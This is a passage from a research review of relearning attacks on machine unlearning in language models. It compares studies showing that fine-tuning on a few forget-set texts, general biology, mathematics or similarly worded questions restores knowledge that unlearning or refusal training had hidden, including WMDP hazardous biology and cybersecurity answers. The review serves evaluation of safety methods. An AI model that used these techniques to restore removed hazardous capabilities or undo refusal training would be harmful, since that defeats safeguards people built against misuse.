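Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. They cite Jain and colleagues, who observed this when studying how fine-tuning changes a network internally. This is plausible because a model learns an invented birthday from a few similar sentences in one short round of training, and unlearning can train against nearly the same sentences. The founding of the World Health Organization may have appeared in thousands of the model's training documents, in many wordings and next to many other facts. A forget set with a few paraphrases covers only a little of that material.

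But the evidence for a general rule is thin because it comes from one dataset, Random Birthdays. That dataset differs from the other three in more than the stage of training at which the model learned it. Its facts all have the same form, and its people have no connection to anything else in the model's training. RMU is also an exception, since facts returned after it whether the model had learned them in pretraining or fine-tuning. An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching a model the same invented facts while varying how often they are repeated and how varied the text is.

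If the difference is real, it matters for TOFU, because models learn about all of its invented authors through fine-tuning. Invented facts make it possible to build a retrained reference, but they may also be unusually easy to remove. Deeb and Roger conclude that their own birthday dataset overestimates the robustness of some methods, and they recommend also testing on knowledge from pretraining. Failure on TOFU still counts against a method. If the titles come back, as they did in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the method hasn't removed even facts that are probably easier to remove. Success on TOFU is less informative, because the same method might only hide what a model learned from the web.

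On TOFU, fine-tuning recovered book titles after gradient ascent, but it recovered almost no birthdays after gradient difference, a closely related method. LoRA may partly explain the difference. Hu and colleagues used it to unlearn the titles, and in their WMDP experiments they found models unlearned this way particularly easy to restore. Another possible reason is that their relearn set names the same authors whose other books they ask about. In Random Birthdays, the people in the relearn set are unrelated to those in the test, so fine-tuning doesn't remind the model of the people it is tested on.

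### Relearning tests in 2026

Some newer work includes a control, such as the retrained reference that Choi and colleagues used. Other papers that propose new unlearning methods still fine-tune on the whole forget set, and two of them reach opposite conclusions about their own methods.

The method in *BLADE* tries to make a model uncertain about the forgotten text without pushing it further than necessary. For each token in the forget set it measures the entropy $H_t$ of the model's prediction, which is highest when the model considers every possible token equally likely. With $n$ tokens of text and a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, it minimizes

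$$L_{\text{forget}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\;\tau\log N-H_t\right).$$

The maximum entropy is $\log N$, and $\tau$ is 0.7, so the loss for a token is zero once the model's entropy on it reaches 70% of the maximum. Between forgetting steps, the method trains the model on the retain set to repair any damage.

On TOFU, the unlearning method in *BLADE* works well until someone fine-tunes the model. Two simple jailbreak prompts extracted the forgotten answers from the smaller of two Llama 3.2 models in less than 3% of attempts. *BLADE* also reports a composite score, which is high if the model stays generally useful, assigns little probability to the forgotten answers and writes responses that share few words with them. The unlearned models scored between 0.80 and 0.85. After one pass of fine-tuning over the forget set, the score fell by 69% on average across two model sizes and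 three forget sets. With PDU, a competing method, it fell by 61%.

A fall of that size from those starting points leaves a score of about 0.25. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that hardly unlearned anything in these tests, scored between 0.15 and 0.26, and its models still gave the answers they were meant to forget an average probability of 84% or more. Fine-tuning had therefore probably restored much of the forgotten material, although the composite score would also fall if fine-tuning had damaged the model's general usefulness. The experiment used a single random seed.

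Because the relearn set contained every answer, the test can't show whether the answers were still in the weights. The comparison with PDU doesn't help, since PDU might have hidden the answers too. *BLADE* reports scores between 0.66 and 0.70 for a retrained reference before any relearning. These are lower than the unlearned models' scores because the composite score rises when a model gives the right answer less probability than a model that never saw it would. So part of the 69% is a fall from a level that a model with no knowledge of the authors wouldn't reach.

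The paper acknowledges that the method is vulnerable to relearning and attributes this to the optimization stopping as soon as traces of the forgotten text disappear from the output, which leaves no safety margin. It also notes that the attacker in this test needs both the weights and the original data. Such an attacker already has the forgotten text, so the relearned model would provide little new information, though perhaps a more convenient way to use it.

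*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents DareU, a method that trains a small classifier to guess which data owner's texts a response draws on. It then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answering forget-set questions in ways that are harder to trace to the owner who wants the data removed. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, the paper reports that the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones fell from 0.91 to 0.41. The figure for a retrained reference model was 0.38, so on this measure DareU came close to its target without going below it.

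Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned on the forget set, and they say that DareU prevents rapid recovery of the forgotten knowledge. They treat this as part of their evidence that the unlearning is genuine. Slow recovery is encouraging, but the knowledge may be gone, or the method may have left the weights in a state that slows fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger raise this objection to relearning time in general, since some methods aim specifically to make fine-tuning slower or harder. The result also may not extend to knowledge from pretraining, because Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on the material in both of their datasets, TOFU and a collection of scientific abstracts, before unlearning it.

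Tests like these would be much more informative if they held some authors out of the fine-tuning. The largest TOFU forget set, which both papers use, covers 20 authors. An experimenter could fine-tune the unlearned model on 16, ask it about the other four, and do the same with the retrained reference. If the unlearned model did clearly better than the reference on those four, the extra knowledge could only have come from its weights.

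## How much returns after fine-tuning on public text such as Wikipedia?

In most experiments so far, fine-tuning an unlearned model on public text restored more than half of the score lost to unlearning, and in some it restored nearly all of it. Anyone can get public text, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes on part of the forget set must already have some of the forgotten material.

### General facts about a hazardous subject

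Hu and colleagues used WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts to unlearn hazardous knowledge from two models, Zephyr and Llama 3 8B. They then picked 15 WMDP questions that the unlearned model could no longer answer correctly, found public web articles related to each, and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background that leave out the answers. For the test, they chose 70 WMDP questions at random, removed the answer options, and had GPT-4 rate each free-form answer from 1 to 10. At least 55 of the 70 were not among the first 15, so GPT-4 had written no background for most of the test questions.

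The table shows the average rating after unlearning and after relearning, and in brackets the share of the lost rating that relearning restored. KL minimization is gradient ascent with an added term that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the base model's.

| Unlearning method | Zephyr, all weights trained | Zephyr, LoRA | Llama 3 8B, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.92 | 5.92 | 3.69 |
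| Gradient ascent | 1.27 → 6.20 (106%) | 1.67 → 5.20 (83%) | 2.41 → 4.00 (124%) |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 → 6.13 (105%) | 1.09 → 5.20 (85%) | 1.00 → 3.03 (75%) |
| KL minimization | 2.19 → 6.14 (106%) | – | 2.61 → 3.93 (122%) |
| NPO | 1.29 → 4.97 (79%) | 1.00 → 5.08 (83%) | 1.38 → 3.47 (90%) |
| SCRUB | 1.06 → 5.87 (99%) | – | 1.06 → 3.43 (90%) |

The relearning step was ordinary fine-tuning for all five unlearning methods, so an attacker wouldn't need to know which of them the developer had used.

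In five of the thirteen cases, the relearned model outscored the base model. Chance could explain this, since an average of 70 ratings between 1 and 10 can have a standard error of up to 0.54, and the relearned models lead by at most 0.31 points. Fine-tuning may also have made the models less likely to refuse. In one of the paper's examples, the base model declined part of a request that the relearned model answered in full. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a chatbot's refusals. Hu and colleagues report no rating for a base model after the same fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much this effect contributed to the scores.

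The two highest percentages are the least informative, because gradient ascent and KL minimization had lowered Llama 3's rating by little more than a point. The rises on Zephyr are more informative. One of them, from 1.27 to 6.20, is too large to be explained by sampling error.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, Zephyr regained a smaller share of its lost rating after gradient ascent and gradient difference when the unlearning had used LoRA than when it had trained all the weights. After NPO, the two shares were close. These results don't show what the paper concludes, that unlearning with LoRA leaves a model particularly easy to restore because it changes the model through a small number of weights. An attacker could still need less fine-tuning to restore a model unlearned with LoRA, which a final rating doesn't measure.

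The experiment also leaves out the stronger, instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, from which common unlearning methods had failed to remove the WMDP knowledge. Hu and colleagues suspect that this model has had so much practice answering questions that unlearning a set of academic articles doesn't stop it from answering questions about them.

### What a rating of 5 out of 10 proves

The unlearned models often answered with repeated fragments, so part of the rise from 1 to 5 or 6 is a return to readable English. A model could gain several points by writing sensible general paragraphs about the subject, which is what the relearn set contains. A control model might also have scored above 1 after the same fine-tuning, but the WMDP experiment didn't include one.

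GPT-4 rates a question and an answer together, so it has to judge correctness from its own knowledge. It does give low ratings to some failures. When one relearned model misread a question and wrote fluently about something else, GPT-4 rated the answer 1, compared with 6 for the base model's answer. But one relearned answer that received a 6, slightly above the base model's average, is a general essay on smart home security. The essay could deserve that rating without teaching a reader anything dangerous.

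Multiple-choice questions give better evidence that particular facts came back, because each has a fixed answer. After gradient ascent, a model scored 24.7% on them, about chance. Fine-tuning on general text about the subject, again without the answers, raised its score to 47.8%. Some of that rise may come from recovered general knowledge of biology and computing, which helps rule out wrong options, but the model had evidently kept some of what the test measures.

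The ratings are good evidence that the unlearned models could still produce relevant answers after a little training. But none of this shows that a relearned model would be practically useful to an attacker, and even a high WMDP score wouldn't show that. An expert in the subject would have to check the answers before anyone could call them usable.

### Memorized passages from a novel

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a model could reproduce a passage it had memorized, which can be checked without expertise. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it had memorized them, then applied the same five unlearning methods to this text. The relearn set was an overview of the series and its three main characters, written by GPT-4, that contained nothing from the eight paragraphs.

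The test used 15 passages of 80 words from the memorized text. The model received the first half of each passage and had to continue it, and ROUGE-L measured how closely the continuation matched the second half. If both texts have 40 words, a score of 0.78 means about 31 words appear in both in the same order.

Before unlearning, the model scored 0.84. The control, a Llama-2 that had never memorized the passages, scored 0.14 after fine-tuning on the same overview, because any two pieces of English prose share a few common words. The last column of the table accounts for this by dividing the relearned model's lead over the control by the lead the model had before unlearning.

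| Unlearning method | Unlearned | Relearned | Share of the loss regained | Share of the lead over the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 | 91% | 91% |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 | 85% | 83% |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.53 | 49% | 56% |
| KL minimization | 0.01 | 0.51 | 60% | 53% |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 | 51% | 43% |

Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered the most. Those unlearned with the other three methods recovered about half of their lead over the control, which is still a lot of text given that the relearn set contains none of its sentences.

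NPO, KL minimization and SCRUB had pushed the score to 0.03 or below, far under the control's 0.14. A model that matches fewer of the story's words than a model that never read it has probably stopped writing normal sentences. Part of the later rise is therefore a return to normal English, which is why the last column is lower for these three methods. Yet the NPO model went from 0.03 to 0.72, so its weights still held most of the passages even though its unlearned output had almost no overlap with the novel.

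ROUGE-L misses some of the memorized text that returns. In one of the failures that Hu and colleagues print, the relearned model continued a passage with sentences from elsewhere in the memorized text. This counts as a wrong answer under ROUGE-L, but it would still concern a copyright holder.

The experiment is small, with 15 prompts from eight paragraphs of one book. The model had learned those paragraphs through fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show what would happen to a novel memorized in pretraining. It still complicates the idea that knowledge from fine-tuning is easy to remove. Deeb and Roger recovered almost no invented birth years after gradient difference, even though they retrained on hundreds of facts of the same kind. Here, after the same unlearning method, fine-tuning on a general description of the characters recovered more than half of the lead. One possible reason is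 that the first correct words of a passage help the model predict the next ones, whereas no earlier text helps it predict a birth year.

### Five or ten examples

Hu and colleagues used relearning text written to suit their test, while Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used existing datasets. They fine-tuned on 5 to 1,000 examples from each of three sources: WMDP's forget set, its retain set (which covers general biology), and WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles that overlaps very little with the hazardous subject. They consider unlearning to have failed if an attacker can regain substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on text that contains little or no information about the answers.

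They attacked three versions of Zephyr. The first was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had published, and the second was one they had unlearned themselves, using NPO with a retain set. The third had undergone no unlearning. Instead, they had trained it to refuse questions about the hazardous subject, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. Nobody claims that refusal training removes knowledge, so the third model is a useful baseline. If unlearning goes deeper than refusal, the knowledge should be harder to restore in the first two models.

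Accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions is below, with the share of the loss regained in brackets. The base model scored 64.4%.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
| 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |
| 1,000 retain-set examples | Full recovery | Full recovery | Full recovery |

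The paper gives exact accuracies only for WMDP's own texts and plots the WikiText results as curves. Li and colleagues had used WikiText as the retain set when they made the RMU model, training Zephyr to keep its activations unchanged on this kind of text, so WikiText is not quite a neutral choice for RMU.

In the row with ten examples, the RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly after fine-tuning on general biology texts. Ten short texts can't contain the answers to 400 specialised questions. The same reasoning applies to the five examples from the forget set. They might answer a question or two, and the paper reports the best result obtained with five examples, but neither point explains a gain of more than 30 percentage points. A relearn set this small can therefore partly substitute for a control model.

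A general improvement in ability can't explain the gain either. Łucki and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. After fine-tuning on five forget-set examples, the RMU model's MMLU accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.0%, while its score on the hazardous biology questions more than doubled.

The result with 1,000 examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because that many texts on general biology could teach a model things that help it answer related questions. Without a control, nobody can measure how much this helps.

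Fine-tuning reversed more of the loss from RMU than from refusal training, by 13 percentage points with five examples and 12 with ten. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning, like safety training, mostly obscures knowledge, and question whether it has any practical advantage.

NPO resisted relearning better, and they see signs of deeper unlearning in this. That reading calls for caution. NPO's resistance came with a loss of general ability, as the model scored 52.1% on MMLU against the base model's 58.1%. The relearning examples also differed. They were plain texts for RMU, but multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 had made from such texts for NPO and DPO, so the columns aren't directly comparable. NPO's resistance also ended somewhere between 10 and 1,000 examples of general biology. If the recovery at 1,000 came mainly from knowledge still in the weights, NPO had only made that knowledge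 harder to reach.

On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the base model scored 42.6%, fine-tuning on five forget-set examples raised RMU's score from 27.7% to 41.7%, NPO's from 32.7% to 40.0% and DPO's from 33.5% to 40.0%. This recovered 94%, 74% and 71% of the lost accuracy, respectively. Łucki and colleagues put less weight on these results because scores had fallen by only 10 to 15 points with the two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, and by 9 with DPO.

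These are all multiple-choice scores, on which an RMU model can regain far more than it does in written answers.

### The developer's own retain set

The retain set is the most natural text to train on after unlearning, but training on a few examples from it can undo the unlearning. A developer might therefore do this by accident in a routine update.

The effect also occurs in image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied classifiers that had unlearned individual images. Accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50% after unlearning. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone, which contains none of those images, raised it to nearly 100% for a wide variety of unlearning methods.

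With images, the experimenter controls the whole setting, so the result is cleaner than any that WMDP allows. It only partly carries over to language models. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, and the report on class relearning discussed earlier found that such models can gain considerable accuracy on a class they never saw. Siddiqui and colleagues made models forget individual images rather than whole classes, so guessing the label is a different problem there, but still possible.

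Standard benchmarks may hide how fragile unlearning in language models is in ordinary use. In *RUBY*, a later paper from the same group as the WMDP and Harry Potter experiments, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue that existing benchmarks pair forget and retain sets that have very little in common. A method then only has to tell two unlike kinds of text apart. They think this gives a false picture of how well unlearning works and leaves room for harmless fine-tuning to bring the knowledge back.

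### Training on school mathematics

General biology could in principle help a model with hazardous biology, but arithmetic can't. In 2026 one researcher took six versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had unlearned WMDP's biology material and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The results, posted online without peer review, cover one model and one relearn set.

The base model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions. ILU, which appears in two rows, is an add-on meant to help other methods' unlearning survive later fine-tuning. IDK-AP trains the model to answer that it doesn't know.

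| Method | WMDP biology | Share of the loss regained | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% → 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% → 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% → 54.7% |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% → 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% → 41.1% |

The RMU model gained 41 percentage points on biology questions after fine-tuning on text with no biology in it, while its general score fell slightly. The gain is therefore hard to attribute to new biology knowledge or general improvement. An RMU model also regained the most in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, which used a different base model and different text, so the method's weakness doesn't seem to depend on the details of either test.

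The model unlearned with gradient difference scored 24.9% on MMLU before the mathematics fine-tuning, which is chance. Unlearning had severely damaged its general abilities, and fine-tuning improved its scores on every subject at once, so the researcher treats its biology score as confounded. The result does show that the unlearning wasn't selective. Mathematics problems don't teach the contents of either test, so most of what the model regained on both must already have been in its weights. It is unclear how much of the 54% biology score reflects hazardous knowledge and how much reflects a general grasp of biology, which would raise a score above 25% even without hazardous knowledge.

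ILU reduced the recovery for both methods that used it, though not to zero. IDK-AP regained the least by a wide margin, but its MMLU accuracy fell by six points during the fine-tuning, so the training may have damaged the model while restoring some of the knowledge. One round of fine-tuning on mathematics is also a weak attack, so low recovery here is little evidence of how much knowledge on-topic text would restore.

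The researcher then read some of the models' responses. The main sample came from a different attack on the two RMU models, one that changes their activations but not their weights. Among answers that changed after this attack, 40% in one model and 47% in the other included reasoning that supported the correct option. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the chosen option, failed to support it or made no sense. A smaller check after the mathematics fine-tuning found a similar pattern.

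Those percentages don't establish that over half of the recovery is an artefact of the test format, because the unlearned models' reasoning often contradicts their answers even on facts they never stopped getting right. On questions that the same models answered correctly both before and after the attack, the reasoning supported the answer in only 60% to 63% of cases and contradicted it in 30% to 37%, compared with about 7% in the original Llama. Much of the confusion is therefore damage from the unlearning itself.

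## Must the text be about the forgotten subject?

The text does not have to be about the forgotten subject. Fine-tuning on school mathematics restored 92% of the accuracy that a Llama model had lost on biology questions after RMU. Still, some texts restore far more than others, and researchers disagree about why. Some think a relearn set works better the closer its subject is to the forgotten material. Others think wording matters more than subject, so sentences structured like the forgotten ones restore the knowledge even when they are about something else.

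### Lists of names

Hu and colleagues compared relearn texts in an artificial setting. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on lists of common English first names until it could recite them. Some of the lists repeated the pair "Anthony Mark". They then made the model unlearn the lists of male names that contained "Anthony Mark", until it never produced the pair. To test the model, they prompted it with shuffled lists of names ending in "Anthony" and counted a success if it then produced the pair.

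| Relearn text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English female names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No relearning | 0% |

They conclude that relearning works better when the text is closer to the forgotten material. But the texts they compared differed in form as well as subject. The Japanese text contained "Anthony", the one name that should have prompted "Mark", yet it worked no better than gibberish. The list of female names left out "Anthony" but resembled the forgotten lists, and it worked somewhat better. Both results fit the second view at least as well as the first.

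The low figures also lack a baseline. "Mark" is a common name, so a model that lists English names will sometimes write it after "Anthony" even if it has recovered none of the forgotten knowledge. The 9% rate after gibberish may mean only that the model had gone back to listing names normally. If the comparison used the same 100 prompts as the main experiment, the gap between 20% and 9% is barely larger than chance could produce.

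### Three grades of relevance

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with real knowledge. Their benchmark, BLUR, supplies relearn sets of high, medium and low relevance for three subjects:

- **Harry Potter:** the high-relevance set describes Harry himself, and the medium one is about wizards and magic in general.
- **WMDP:** the high-relevance set is the general background text from the group's earlier experiments, and the medium one is college biology.
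- **RWKU**, a benchmark in which models have to forget 200 famous people: the high-relevance set covers films and celebrities loosely connected with those people, and the medium one covers car brands.

The low-relevance set is always 20 paragraphs of lorem ipsum, a pseudo-Latin filler text. BLUR has no relearn sets for TOFU because it is hard to grade how relevant a text is to invented people.

The score is a variant of ROUGE-L. It is the fraction of words in the base model's answer that the new answer repeats in the same order, so the base model would score 1.

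| Subject and method | Unlearned | High relevance | Medium | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
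| RWKU, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The scores follow the order of relevance in eight of the nine rows. In the ninth, text about car brands was slightly better than text about celebrities at bringing back facts about famous people. Hu, Kale and colleagues write that relearning raised the score for every subject and method, even with text of little relevance, but the filler lowered all three scores on RWKU.

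The high-relevance text may lead on Harry Potter partly because the model learns some answers directly from it. Yoon and colleagues, who reran the benchmark, print ten of its Harry Potter questions. One asks for Harry's birthday, and the high-relevance text gives the date.

### Equal training for every text

Yoon and colleagues object to BLUR's ranking for two reasons. BLUR fine-tunes for one pass through each relearn set, and the sets differ in size, so a larger set gives the model more training steps. The score also fluctuates during fine-tuning, so a single measurement at the end of the pass may come near one text's peak but during another's dip. On WMDP after NPO, for example, college biology was ahead of the high-relevance text early in training but behind it at the end. Those two texts received the same number of steps, so only the second objection applies to the gap between them.

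The rerun gave every text the same number of steps, scored the model after each step and kept the highest score. It used gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without KL minimization's extra term. In this setup, more relevant texts lost most of their advantage. The medium-relevance text often did nearly as well as the high-relevance one, and on Harry Potter even lorem ipsum did about as well as both.

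Using the highest score from any fine-tuning step is a fair way to test what the weights still contain, but people who restore forgotten knowledge by accident don't stop at the best step. Using the highest score also makes a text that has no effect seem to help a little.

Lorem ipsum contains no information about Harry Potter, so whatever the unlearned model regained from fine-tuning on it must already have been in the weights. It is less clear that the model regained facts, since ordinary phrases also raise a ROUGE-L score.

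### The same question about other authors

To test wording directly, Yoon and colleagues needed a measure of it. They count the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, which is called the Levenshtein distance $d$. For strings of length $|s_1|$ and $|s_2|$, the similarity is

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

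Identical strings score 1. "Born in Rome" and "born in Paris" differ by five edits, and the longer string has 13 characters, so their similarity is $1-5/13$, or 0.62. "Born in Rome" and "died in Rome" score 0.67. The formula counts a shared place name as much as a shared sentence pattern, although only the pattern is a matter of form. The similarity of two datasets is the average over all pairs of sentences.

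The main experiment used a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned all of TOFU and then unlearned ten of its authors. The target questions give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name. One of the answers is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The two relearn sets are:

- **The form set**, which asks for the full names of other authors, ones the model was never meant to forget. Its similarity to the target questions and answers is 0.45.
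- **The topic set**, which contains all the other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. Its similarity is 0.23.

The form set restored more names than the topic set after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. In one series of results, the topic set restored no names at any point, while the form set restored 20% after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47. SCRUB had hidden the names soonest, but the form set restored all of them. There were at most ten authors to name, so each answer moves the rate by about ten percentage points, but the gap between the sets is far too large for that to matter.

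Yoon and colleagues also fine-tuned a retrained reference model on both relearn sets, and it produced none of the ten authors' names at any step. This makes the result one of the best-controlled on TOFU.

The finding held for two other measures of sentence form, one based on part-of-speech sequences and one on grammatical structure. Relearn sets chosen with each of the three measures restored 60% to 80% of the names. The form set also worked on models unlearned by training all their weights, and on Phi-1.5. LoRA restored names faster than training all the weights did, but its learning rate was 50 times higher, which could explain the difference.

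Training the model to refuse or to say "I don't know" hid the names sooner than gradient ascent and NPO did, but fine-tuning on the form set then restored nearly all of them within a few steps. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered fewer names. Łucki and colleagues similarly found on WMDP that fine-tuning on five or ten examples restored more knowledge after refusal training than after NPO.

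### Wording or the kind of question?

The topic set's failure is odd because the set contains the missing names. One of its answers is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which is close to the fact needed for the target question. The set probably fails because its questions give a name and the answer is a detail, while the target questions give details and the answer is a name. Language models often can't reverse a fact they learned in one direction, and the retrained reference couldn't here either.

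The form set trains the model to give a name from a place and a date, so it shares both its wording and its task with the target questions. The experiment is good evidence that text about other people can bring back forgotten names, and that text about the right people can fail to. It doesn't show whether the wording or the task is responsible. An experimenter could separate the two by fine-tuning on questions that ask for other authors' names in entirely different words.

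A second experiment targeted knowledge the model had learned in pretraining. Yoon and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Llama-2-7B on fan discussions and trivia about Harry Potter, then tested it on ten trivia questions. The form set contained similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday. The topic set was BLUR's high-relevance text, which contains at least partial answers to five of the ten questions. Fine-tuning on the topic set had little effect, while the form set sharply raised GPT-4o's ratings of the answers, in some cases above their level before unlearning.

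Recovery alone can't take a model past its starting point. The base model here had no chatbot training, so practice with questions and short answers would probably have improved its ratings too. The topic set was continuous prose and gave no such practice. It contained half the answers but barely helped, which suggests that the ratings depended heavily on whether the model answered in the expected way.

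A third experiment addresses this problem. The model had unlearned WMDP's scientific articles, and the target was a passage from one of them. One relearn set copied the passage's sentences but replaced the informative words with irrelevant ones. The other copied the form of the five test questions and filled it with nonsense. The first set brought the ratings almost back to the base model's level. The second had a much weaker effect, though it should have worked best if practice with the test format were enough.

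This is the strongest evidence that the wording of the forgotten text matters separately from the wording of the test. But it again doesn't fully separate form from subject, because the altered passage still named the proteins that the original was about, while the imitation questions named nothing from it. The test also has only five questions.

### Does similarity explain BLUR?

Yoon and colleagues argue that sentence form can also explain the results on BLUR. They measured how similar each of BLUR's relearn sets is to the forgotten material.

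| Subject | High relevance | Medium | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.177 |
| Harry Potter | 0.189 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| RWKU | 0.225 | 0.222 | 0.188 |

The three values are close together on Harry Potter, as were the three recoveries in the rerun. On RWKU, the top two values are nearly equal, as were the recoveries BLUR reported.

These numbers are weak support. Lorem ipsum scores about 0.18 against English text because any two strings share some letters, and every value in the table is close to that floor. By comparison, the form set in the TOFU experiment scored 0.45. A difference of 0.02 or 0.05 near the floor may reflect little more than sentence length. On WMDP and RWKU, similarity also falls in the same order as relevance, so results on these two benchmarks can't show which of the two matters. The results in BLUR may not depend on wording, even if those on TOFU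 do.

### Templates and names

Yoon and colleagues explain the TOFU result by suggesting that unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard phrases around the names. Many answers begin with something like "The full name of the author is". They call this part the template and the name the keyword. Because the questions and answers repeat the same patterns, gradient ascent repeatedly suppresses those patterns and affects the names less.

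To measure this, they divide the average loss on the template by the average loss on the name:

$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}.$$

If the average loss were 6 on the template and 2 on the name, the ratio would be 3, meaning the standard phrase was harder to predict than the name. In the experiments, the ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Fine-tuning on questions about other authors' names then restored the template, and the forgotten names came back with it. In the unlearned model, the form set's activations and gradients were also much closer to those of the target questions than the topic set's were.

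A further test used no fine-tuning. The unlearned model received the question and the opening of the answer, up to the point where the name should come. It supplied the right name about 90% of the time, even after unlearning had mostly stopped it from answering when given only the question. The model had therefore retained the names but lost the ability to begin the sentence. This test measures nearly the same thing as the loss on the name, which is also computed with the correct opening in place, but its result is easier to interpret.

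That is a shallow kind of forgetting, since anyone who can write the start of an answer can get round it. It also limits how far the result applies. The form set may work so well on these models because they had lost only the stock phrase that leads to the name. If unlearning had affected the names themselves, restoring the phrase would do much less.

### Paraphrasing the forget set

If the names are left untouched because the phrasing repeats, varying the phrasing should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the target questions in many styles and left the answers unchanged. One rewritten question asks who was born in Kuwait City on a certain day and later became an author. They removed rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. The similarity between the form set's questions and those in the forget set fell from 0.45 to 0.22.

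Gradient ascent on the rewritten questions made the model stop producing the names in fewer steps. The loss ratio settled near 1, so the model had become about as bad at predicting the names as at predicting the phrases around them. After 50 unlearning steps, the form set no longer brought back any names. When given the opening of the answer, the model produced 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none later. Paraphrases from Llama 3 8B protected the model nearly as well as GPT-4o's, so the method doesn't depend on an expensive model.

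Paraphrasing also did less damage to the rest of the model. Each figure below averages three scores between 0 and 1, which measure the wording of the model's answers, its confidence in the correct answer, and its preference for correct over incorrect answers.

| What the test covers | Original forget set | Paraphrased forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Real authors | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| World facts | 0.61 | 0.61 |
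| TOFU authors the model should keep | 0.16 | 0.31 |

The value in the last row nearly doubles but is still poor. After unlearning with the paraphrases, the model gave the correct answers about these authors an average probability of only 0.06. Some of the resistance to relearning may therefore reflect general damage to what the model knew about TOFU's authors. However, the model unlearned on the original questions was damaged even more and still recovered.

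The relearning test was also too easy. The form set imitates the original questions, so it no longer resembles the unlearned text once that text has been paraphrased. The theory behind the method predicts that such a set will be weak for relearning. A harder test would ask about other authors in the same varied styles as the paraphrases. The result with the supplied openings is better evidence that paraphrasing extended the unlearning to the names, because that test doesn't depend on the choice of relearn set.

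### Biology texts that restore cybersecurity

Neither subject nor wording explains the results of Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*. They studied two relatives of RMU. Instead of pulling the activations on forget-set text towards noise, representational addition (RAd) adds a vector $v$ to the activations that the base model would have had, so the target is

$$h_{\text{base}}(x)+c\,v.$$

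Representational ablation (RAb) removes the part of the activations that points along $v$. This vector can be random or represent a concept such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal, which the researchers locate by training a simple classifier on the model's activations. Both methods use WikiText as the retain set.

They applied these methods to Zephyr-7B to unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts together. Following the protocol of Łucki and colleagues, they then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 samples of forget-set text, related text from the same field, or WikiText. A small number of samples from the forget set or from related text could fully restore the knowledge, but WikiText did not.

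The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on only five forget-set texts from one field. The base model scored 63.9% on biology and 43.3% on cybersecurity. The table leaves out RAb with a random vector, which hardly unlearned anything.

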